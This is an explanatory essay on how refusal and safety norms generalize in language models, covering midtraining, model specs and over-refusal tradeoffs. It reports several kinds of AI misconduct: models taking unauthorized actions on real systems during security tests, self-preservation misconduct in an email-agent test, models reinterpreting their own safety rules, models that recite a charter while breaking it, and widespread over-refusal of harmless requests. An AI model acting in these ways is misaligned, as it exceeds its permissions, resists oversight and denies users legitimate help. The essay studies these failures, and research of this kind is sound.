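By Shepard's law, a norm should fail most often in cases far from the training examples. A developer could find these gaps by measuring distance, but not by comparing the wording of requests, which is a poor measure of it. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the harmful requests unchanged, yet refusals fell sharply when they added tools. They also cite earlier work in which the internal directions associated with refusal carried over between languages, even though nearly every word differs. These results suggest that, inside the model, a request can be closer to its translation than to the same request with tools attached, though refusal rates may still differ between languages.

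*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured closeness inside the model for a different norm, that of declining to answer when the answer would be wrong. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual statements to complete, such as where a person was born, and sorted its mistakes into two kinds. Some were blind guesses, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person. Others came from a real but misleading association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he is closely linked to. To tell the two kinds apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and checked how much the model's output changed.

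Late in the model's processing, the blind guesses resembled one another, with an average similarity of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The misleading associations averaged about 0.2 and overlapped with the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to decline 1,000 questions that had led to blind guesses and another to decline 1,000 that had led to misleading associations. Both copies also trained on 1,000 questions with their correct answers.

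The copy trained on blind guesses declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with misleading associations and 29.5% of those the model had originally answered correctly. It was therefore no better than before at telling misleading associations from correct answers. It may have learned something closer to "decline questions about obscure people", since nearly all of the model's answers about the least-known subjects were blind guesses. That norm is too narrow, because it doesn't cover the mistake about Obama, and too broad, because the model sometimes has the right answer about somebody obscure.

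The copy trained on misleading associations declined only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that led to blind guesses. The more varied examples taught the model less here, although in the Bayesian theory varied examples should extend a norm. Variety helps only if the examples share a feature that the model can detect and that the answered questions lack. Likewise, a model can't learn the boundary from a near miss if it represents both sides in almost the same way.

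*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a more extreme result, in which models trained to decline between one and six classes of question about individuals did not generalize from one class to another. Both studies concern factual questions, where declining depends on the model's knowledge. A norm against helping with theft may generalize more easily, because the harmful purpose is usually clear from the request.

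*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) describes a more direct way to study how distance affects refusal of harmful requests. The design is to fine-tune three open models on a selection from 47 closely grouped prompts, then test refusal on 2,999 others at varied distances, measured in each model's own representations. The prompts come from a collection of requests that language models worded to get past refusals, which is in effect a deliberate search for cases that training missed. A test like this can show how refusal changes with distance from the training examples, but the distances depend on the model, so a developer could not assume that the same examples leave the same gaps in another one.

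### Does alignment training usually generalize poorly?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team studies what happens inside models, and part of its work is investigating misconduct, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. It therefore sees many failures, and has less to investigate when training generalizes well.

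The failures are real, though, and they did not end with Claude 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. In another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, and Anthropic partly blamed poor operational security. But it also identified a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, which is close to what the 2025 scenarios had tested. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model released since Opus 4.5, so better results on those scenarios did not mean that it had eliminated the broader problem.

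Kutasov and colleagues had warned of this. Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct in the agent tests, but they wrote that they could not rule out harmful actions in situations the tests didn't cover. They also didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Work outside Anthropic also provides evidence of good generalization. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic scenarios improved its models on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They used their own training data because OpenAI had not published the details of its data. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved in areas the training had not covered and became harder to push into a bad persona. Results for the other models were much weaker.

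Lindsey seems right that safety training often generalizes poorly, but this is not inevitable. The same model learned little from 30 million tokens of its own acceptable behavior and a great deal from 3 million tokens of careful advice. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their newer models had less room to improve and that their training data was not good enough to teach them much. If data quality was the main problem, their weaker results agree with Anthropic's finding that unrevised advice barely helped Sonnet 4.

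## Do stated reasons fix the scope better than more examples?

In Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, examples of an AI behaving well and giving its ethical reasons prevented far more misconduct than examples of good behavior alone. Perhaps the reasons helped by making it clearer which norm the examples illustrated. Similarly, a child learns more about the mud rule from hearing that mud makes the kitchen floor slippery than from another scolding.

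In the Bayesian theory, a reason can work as a prior. The people in Ayars and Nichols's experiments came to expect a certain kind of rule after learning several others, and a stated reason can create such an expectation directly. Suppose the developer in the filing-cabinet example explains that the model should refuse because the owner hasn't agreed. This fits the middle norm, "no help getting into property without permission", much better than the other two. Let the learner now find the middle norm 1,000 times as plausible as either of them. The table shows the probability it gives that norm after seeing one, three or five refused office thefts:

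| | One theft | Three thefts | Five thefts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong sampling, no reason | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| Strong sampling, with the reason | 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Weak sampling, no reason | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weak sampling, with the reason | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Under strong sampling, repeated examples eventually outweigh even a strong reason, but under weak sampling they don't weaken it. Fine-tuning on responses seems closer to weak sampling, so reasons should be especially useful there.

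One example of the model refusing to help someone break into a car would also have ruled out the narrowest norm, but a developer would have thought to add it only if they suspected that the model might get car break-ins wrong. A stated reason can cover cases that nobody foresaw, provided the model applies it.

### Two lessons from the same cheeses

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave language models reasons before showing them examples. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Li and colleagues added a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict varied machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

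For their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One explained them by the value of affordable things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These examples fit either value, or just a taste in cheese.

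The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less strongly.

The last comparison matters because the documents might simply teach the values, without affecting what the model learns from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the combination added:

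extra effect = (documents and examples) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50% of the time with neither the cheese examples nor the documents, 52% with only the examples, 60% with only the documents, and 75% with both. The extra effect of combining them is 75 − 52 − 60 + 50 = 13 percentage points.

Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a positive extra effect in seven of twelve cases, one of them marginal, and no reliable effect in the other five. For Llama, the extra effect was 16 points for the American values but slightly negative for affordability. For Mistral Nemo, it was 20 points for affordability and almost nothing for the American values. The team lacked some of the original data and scoring code and trained each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Still, the documents taught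 the values more reliably than they changed what the models learned from the cheese examples.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining's effect on the kind of misconduct that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

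The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with one question and one answer. In the version shown below, the answers also included the model's reasoning. This follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written principles before it answers. Baines and colleagues later ran the released models through the same test:

| Misconduct rate | Before this training | After examples with reasoning | After documents, then the same examples |
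| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B, original test | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, repeat | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3 32B, original test | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B, repeat | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the examples produced most of the drop in misconduct, and the documents lowered it by only another 7 points in the original test and 3 in the repeat.

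Documents can also replace many examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many examples to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about one sixtieth as many when the examples contained only answers, and one tenth as many when they included reasoning. These figures don't count the documents. If an example averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 examples would contain 40 million tokens, so midtraining may reduce the number of examples much more than the total amount of text.

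With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct even without the documents. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped. These examples also contained reasons, in the responses instead of in separate documents, so examples without reasons did not produce this result.

Other work suggests that the effects of training on documents can fade. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose the right action and explained why they avoided the wrong one. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that misbehaved, then trained both copies to reason about mathematics, code and other questions. The copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but mostly scored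 about the same in more realistic conversations. When they acted as agents, neither differed reliably on average from a copy trained without the documents.

These documents were about invented AIs, not a developer's norms. The researchers also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the model had no examples of good conduct for the reasons to explain. In Li's experiments, too, documents alone were much less effective than documents followed by examples.

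### Explained values or more rules?

A developer who can lengthen a spec could explain the existing rules or add more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared these options by writing three specs based on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and the team used equal amounts of training text for all three.

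Both additions reduced misconduct. The team also read the models' reasoning for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

These results support explaining values. A model that has learned a rule's purpose can apply the rule to situations its wording doesn't cover, and is less likely to apply it in ways that defeat that purpose.

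Detailed rules are useful because values can be too vague to settle a particular case. The aim of keeping Hart's park quiet did not settle whether to allow the toy car, but a subrule about toys would. Detailed rules also did well in this experiment, even though the test may have favored explanations because it covered one kind of misconduct, where hardly anyone disputes the right answer. Subrules might have a larger advantage where people disagree about the boundary, as with requests for help in biology.

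Anthropic leans towards values over rules. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional trusted to use judgment instead of a checklist. They expect judgment, together with a few well-understood rules, to generalize better than unexplained constraints. In their view, training even a narrow behavior "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". A control experiment in the work on emergent misalignment fits this view, since a model learned something different from the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a security course.

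But Askell and colleagues also say that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its Model Spec combines a small set of rules that no user can override with a larger set of defaults that users can change. Many sections include a borderline example with an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. For instance, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco company should write the plan without asking the user to justify the company ethically. OpenAI argues that specific guidance makes a model's behavior more consistent, since the model rarely knows a user's full situation. It also argues that people can debate a written rule more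 easily than a model's private judgment.

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue it on their own initiative, but it does want them to use the spec's statement of aims to resolve ambiguous cases. It also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad dispositions that rules can't fully capture. It considers deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution to unintended generalization.

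Li's comparison does not show which company is right. Both companies use rules and reasons, and in the experiment, adding more rules or adding reasons to a short list of rules helped.

### Refusals with and without reasons

A developer can also put reasons into the refusals themselves. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and changed the responses. Some responses had only a stock refusal phrase, some had only the reason for refusing, and some had the phrase followed by the reason. The researchers also compared reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, with generic reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless requests and two sets of harmful ones:

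| Responses used in training | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic reason only | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason that names the act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

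Removing the phrase and naming the act raised the share of XSTest requests that the model answered from 39% to 80%, while safety fell by 2 to 3 points. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 49% to 83%, but safety fell more, by 5 points on one harmful set and 8 on the other.

Much of this gain came from removing the stock phrase. When the researchers began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with safety, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest requests. With fifteen different refusal phrases, it answered 55%, more than with a single phrase but less than with none. Moving the phrase from the beginning of the response to the end raised the rate from 39% to 60%.

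A likely explanation is that a model writes its answer from left to right. If every refusal in training starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever it sees an alarming word, so it has already refused by the time it reaches the reason. If refusals start with the reason instead, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the opening depends on what the person asked, and the model has no similar reason to give when someone asks how to blow up a balloon.

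Kim and Kim's other analyses fit this explanation. They examined which words most influenced Llama's responses to 79 harmless requests. When Llama was trained on reasons alone, the most influential words mattered to the meaning in 78 cases. That fell to 7 cases when it was trained on both the phrase and the reason, and in 48 cases the most influential words were isolated ones that sounded risky.

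Comparing the two kinds of reason gives the best evidence that a reason's content matters, because neither kind comes with a refusal phrase. Reasons that named the act raised the share of XSTest requests answered by 14 points over generic reasons. Reasons also help without fine-tuning. With two safety examples in the prompt, Llama answered 81% of the XSTest requests when the examples gave only reasons and 52% when they began with a refusal phrase.

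### A dial for constitutional training

Reasons can also push a norm too far. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Both collections consisted of advice to users and stories about AIs. The researchers trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, on each collection and subtracted one from the other to remove the effects of style and format:

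adjusted weights = original weights + α × (constitution adapter − handbook adapter)

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and raising α strengthens the effect. The training included no harmful requests or attempts to trick the model. Even so, at α = 1 the adjustment raised Qwen3.5 4B's success rate at resisting attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages by about 30 percentage points.

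But the model also refused harmless requests more often, by 10 to 18 points. Protection and over-refusal both rose and fell with α. Against the multi-message attacks, this method gave more protection than directly strengthening the model's internal refusal signal, for the same amount of over-refusal.

The handbook adapter alone made the model easier to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the protection came from the constitution's content rather than the documents' style. That content also raised over-refusal, so it seems to have made the model more cautious in general, in addition to anything it taught about which requests are harmful. The documents combined reasons with examples of good conduct, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

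Putting the reasons in the prompt worked less well. Including a summary of the constitution had no significant effect on several kinds of misconduct in simulated conversations, though it helped somewhat when the model acted as an agent. Safety instructions in a prompt also lost their effect when long passages from unrelated books separated them from a subsequent attack.

### Reciting a reason without acting on it

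A model could learn to repeat the reasons for a norm without letting them affect what it does. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Their charter assigns each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. It has further rules for ties and never mentions price. The rival policy is to hire the cheapest crew.

They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one policy or the other. Then they fine-tuned all the copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which both policies led to the same choice of crew. When the policies later led to different choices, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the other copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheese, the documents determined what the models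 learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant broke the charter to hire the cheapest crew. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, its answers about the rules were still correct, and they favored the rules over profit about as often as before. It also began to follow the charter less often when the charter's crew cost more.

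In another experiment, they trained a model with rewards instead of demonstrations and let it reason before answering. It often discussed the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it, but still hired the cheapest crew.

The reversal is less strange than it looks, because only 164 examples, 2% of the total, favored either policy. The other 8,028 fit both equally well. Suppose the documents make the charter a million times as plausible as the cheapest-crew policy, and the learner assumes that 5% of examples are mistakes. Each example that breaks the charter then favors the cheapest-crew policy by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Five of them favor it by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, to 1, which outweighs the documents. A reason that works as a prior can settle how to interpret ambiguous examples, but many clear examples against it will outweigh it. The fine-tuning contained no conversations about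 the charter, so the model could fit every example without changing what it said about the rules.

This calculation does not explain everything. Baines and colleagues also replaced 2% of the spec-supporting examples in Li's test of agents with responses that violated the spec. Misconduct by Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped, but the few bad examples did damage far out of proportion to their number. Developers can include such examples by accident. The refusal to research robbery laws in Kentucky, which Pham and colleagues found in a public collection of safety data, contradicts any sensible reason for refusing to help with robbery.

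Models also often failed to follow rules that were described in the training documents but not covered by the fine-tuning examples. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a copy trained without the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses only in general terms, without worked cases.

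In a related experiment, the team invented a version of Python with eight new rules and demonstrated only four of them in fine-tuning. The largest model's use of those four rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%, although no demonstration contradicted them. The model may have treated their absence from the demonstrations as evidence that they did not apply, as a learner using strong sampling would, or it may have begun to forget them.

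Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an invented setting, and large developers may have better unpublished methods. Still, the results show that a developer can't check whether a model follows a norm by asking it to explain the norm.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated rules match its behavior. Training on 756 requests improved the match, including for principles and categories of request left out of training. But a model can also improve the match by changing its stated rules to fit bad behavior. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. A developer who wants the stated reasons to determine the norm's scope has to keep the stated norm fixed and train the behavior to fit it.

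## Where should the boundary fall when the two errors cost different amounts?

A learner that has both examples and reasons will still be unsure about some requests. In the filing-cabinet example, after one example of refusing to help with office theft, a strong-sampling learner assigned a probability of 0.20 to the norm covering a car break-in and 0.04 to it covering the locksmith question. Whether the learner should refuse either request also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

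### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that the norm applies, Cn the cost of applying it needlessly and Cm the cost of missing a case. Refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cn. Helping is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Refusing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × Cn < p × Cm, which rearranges to p > Cn/(Cn + Cm)

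| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless refusal | Threshold | Car break-in (0.20) | Locksmith question (0.04) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.50 | Help | Help |
| 9 times as much | 0.10 | Refuse | Help |
| 99 times as much | 0.01 | Refuse | Refuse |

The learner's probabilities are the same in all three rows. In the last row, it refuses the locksmith question despite a 96% probability that the norm doesn't cover it. Over-refusal can therefore occur without any fault in the learning, solely because wrongly answering is treated as much worse than wrongly refusing.

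Safety training sets how much worse one error is than the other, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. The training loss gives refusals a weight of α and helpful answers a weight of 1 − α. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that minimizes this loss favors refusal when p is above 1 − α, so α = 0.9 counts a miss as nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. But this weighting can't explain all over-refusal. Xue and colleagues gave refusals a weight of only 0.2, which implies a threshold of about 0.8, but their model had learned the wrong boundary and still refused 71% of the harmless versions of its training requests.

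The probability p can also combine two sources of uncertainty for the learner: whether the developer wants the norm to cover a kind of request, and whether the person asking is a locksmith or a burglar. More training examples can resolve the first but not the second.

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) analyzes the same decision for a filter, a separate program that blocks a model's answer if it looks unsafe. In its cost model, showing an unsafe answer costs 1 and blocking a safe one costs λ. If the user gains nothing from an answer, the filter should block when the probability of harm exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the rule above in different symbols. If each answer shown also brings a gain of u, the threshold rises to (u + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/9, a gain of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.19, so a developer who ignores this gain will block too many answers.

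### Rare harms and common mistakes

Most people who use a language model want nothing harmful, which makes even a small rate of false refusals expensive. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 95 | 9,999 |
| Answered | 5 | 989,901 |

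Only 0.9% of the 10,094 refusals are correct. The model refuses about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so these refusals are worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is more than 105 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The ratio of 99 that justified refusing the locksmith question would be too low to justify them.

Catching the last five harmful requests would hardly change the share of refusals that are correct, but cutting the false-refusal rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9%. The setting affects it even more. If one request in 100 were harmful, as might happen in a tool that attracts attackers, 49% of the original model's refusals would be correct. A test set that is half harmful requests makes the same model look far more accurate than it would be in ordinary use.

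### How models trade the two errors

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May 2026, measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. Its authors, Al Hasan and Biswas, collected over 7.1 million responses on four sets of test prompts. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
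| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0% |

Both Qwen models did better than Llama 3 on both errors, and Qwen2.5 32B also did better than DeepSeek-R1 on both, so neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-R1 is a good choice. Choosing between those two depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless refusal. If one in 100 of these requests were harmful, Llama 3 would be the better of the two only if a miss were more than about 37 times as bad as a needless refusal.

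Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the errors are independent and don't trade off in any predictable way. The first claim is a good reason not to judge safety by refusal rates, but the second goes too far. Models differ in skill, which tends to move both error rates in the same direction, and in caution, which moves them in opposite directions. These effects can cancel out across a group of models, leaving almost no correlation, even if making any one model more cautious lowers one error rate and raises the other.

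The harmful-compliance figures are also less certain than the refusal figures. Two judge models scored the responses. Their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. On prompts about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. This tenfold difference makes it hard to choose a threshold precisely. The audit also covers only older open models.

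Figures for newer models come from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, compares five models on single requests in seven languages. Anthropic tested them through its programming interface (API) without extra instructions, and again with the instructions it adds on its chat site, claude.ai:

| Model | Harmful requests mishandled, API | Harmful requests mishandled, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
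| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not available | 0.03% | Not available |

The site's instructions made all four available models miss fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. Because each model's weights stayed the same, these results show a trade-off that the comparison across 21 models could not. If one request in 100 were harmful, the instructions would be worthwhile for Fable 5.1 if a miss were more than 7 times as bad as a needless refusal, and for Sonnet 5 if it were more than 37 times as bad.

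Some of the misses are debatable. Anthropic graded strictly, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many of the failed responses actively discouraged drug use, and a harm reduction worker might have passed them.

The table also leaves out the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the API test, but its filters block some harmless cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" there because the model had become better at cyberattacks. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes a needless block less of a problem and so justifies blocking requests that are less likely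 to be harmful.

Anthropic made similar choices with earlier models in 2026. In June, it reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. With Opus 5 in July, Anthropic set the boundary by type of code. It began to allow searches for security flaws in source code, which mostly help defenders, but continued to block them in compiled programs, where attackers more often need them.

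### Answers between yes and no

The threshold rule assumes that a model must either help fully or refuse. Often it can do something in between, such as explaining in general terms how car thieves work without giving instructions. Suppose that a needless refusal costs 1 and full help to a thief costs 9, as before. Let a general answer cost 0.3 if the person is honest, because it is less useful, and 1 if the person is a thief:

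| Response | Expected cost at p = 0.04 | Expected cost at p = 0.20 | Expected cost at p = 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full help | 0.36 | 1.80 | 5.40 |
| General answer | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Refusal | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With these costs, the general answer is best for any p between about 0.04 and 0.41, so two thresholds replace the single one at 0.10.

OpenAI trains its models to use this band. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company moved away from training models to judge the user's intent. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

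A model trained on safe completions learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Training then rewards each response by

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer might score 0.6 and 0.95, for a reward of 0.57. Intent still matters if somebody says they want to blow up a building. Under the policy, the model should then refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

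The team compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the intent was unclear and 10 where it was malicious. Those two models differed in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence about the method. In that comparison, safe completions improved safety where the intent was unclear and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts.

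Safe answers also became more helpful. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most for malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. Ratings from human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy are more independent evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses and 87% of the refusal-trained responses safe.

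The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting the mistakes doesn't show this difference, because a vague hint and a working recipe each count as one.

The reward formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a severe violation and a safe but completely useless answer both score 0. This is a weakness when harms are extreme. Suppose that, by the model's estimate, a full answer has a 90% chance of a perfect score and a 10% chance of being graded a severe violation. Its expected reward is 0.9, well above the 0.57 for a general answer. A developer who considers a severe violation 99 times as bad as a useless reply has to build that difference into the safety score.

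*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity so that it explains its refusals and offers constructive alternatives. This makes mistaken refusals less harmful without moving the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

The model can also ask the user for more information. Suppose one in five people who ask how to open a certain locked car are thieves, and helping a thief is nine times as bad as refusing an owner. The model should then refuse anyone whose chance of being a thief is above 10%, so without more information it should refuse everybody. Now suppose it asks whose car it is, and all the owners answer honestly. If 30% of the thieves lie, somebody who claims to own the car has a 7% chance of being a thief, and the model should help. If half the thieves lie, the chance is 11%, and the model should refuse everybody whether or not it asks.

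Asking therefore works only if lying is uncommon or the model can check the answer. In its September tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and that it accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

A developer can also reduce the number of cases that fall near the threshold. When a miss is nine times as costly as the other error, the best available decision has an expected cost of 0.90 at the threshold, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.01 and 0.10 at p = 0.90. Ball and Haupt therefore train the model to avoid answers that are hard for its filter to classify. They fine-tuned four small models on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to trick the model. With the filter in place, average harm scores fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for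 Qwen2.5 7B. Helpfulness rose reliably for two models and did not change reliably for the other two.

When the reward left out helpfulness, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything. The full reward, as printed, oddly gives one point more to an answer the filter is certain is unsafe than to an equally useful answer it is certain is safe. The filter would block the unsafe answer, so the whole system could still be safe, but a model trained this way may not be safe without its filter.

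### Who pays for each error

A needless refusal hurts the person who asked, while a miss usually hurts somebody outside the conversation, such as the owner of the car. Both errors affect the developer only indirectly. One well-publicized crime may hurt a company more than thousands of users quietly giving up, which would push its threshold for refusing below the one that is best for everybody. Competition for customers pushes the threshold up, because users who are refused too often can switch to another company.

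Ball and Haupt add the user's losses to society's, but assume that the user's gains from an unsafe answer don't count. This assumption is easy to accept for a burglar but harder for a drug user who will inject anyway and wants to avoid an infection. The strict grading of Fable 5.1 would count some helpful answers to that drug user as misses.

The harm from these errors can also fall unevenly among honest users. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 12% of those about Latinos, and the closely related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata complied with 9% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the audit. An average error rate would hide which groups each kind of error affected.

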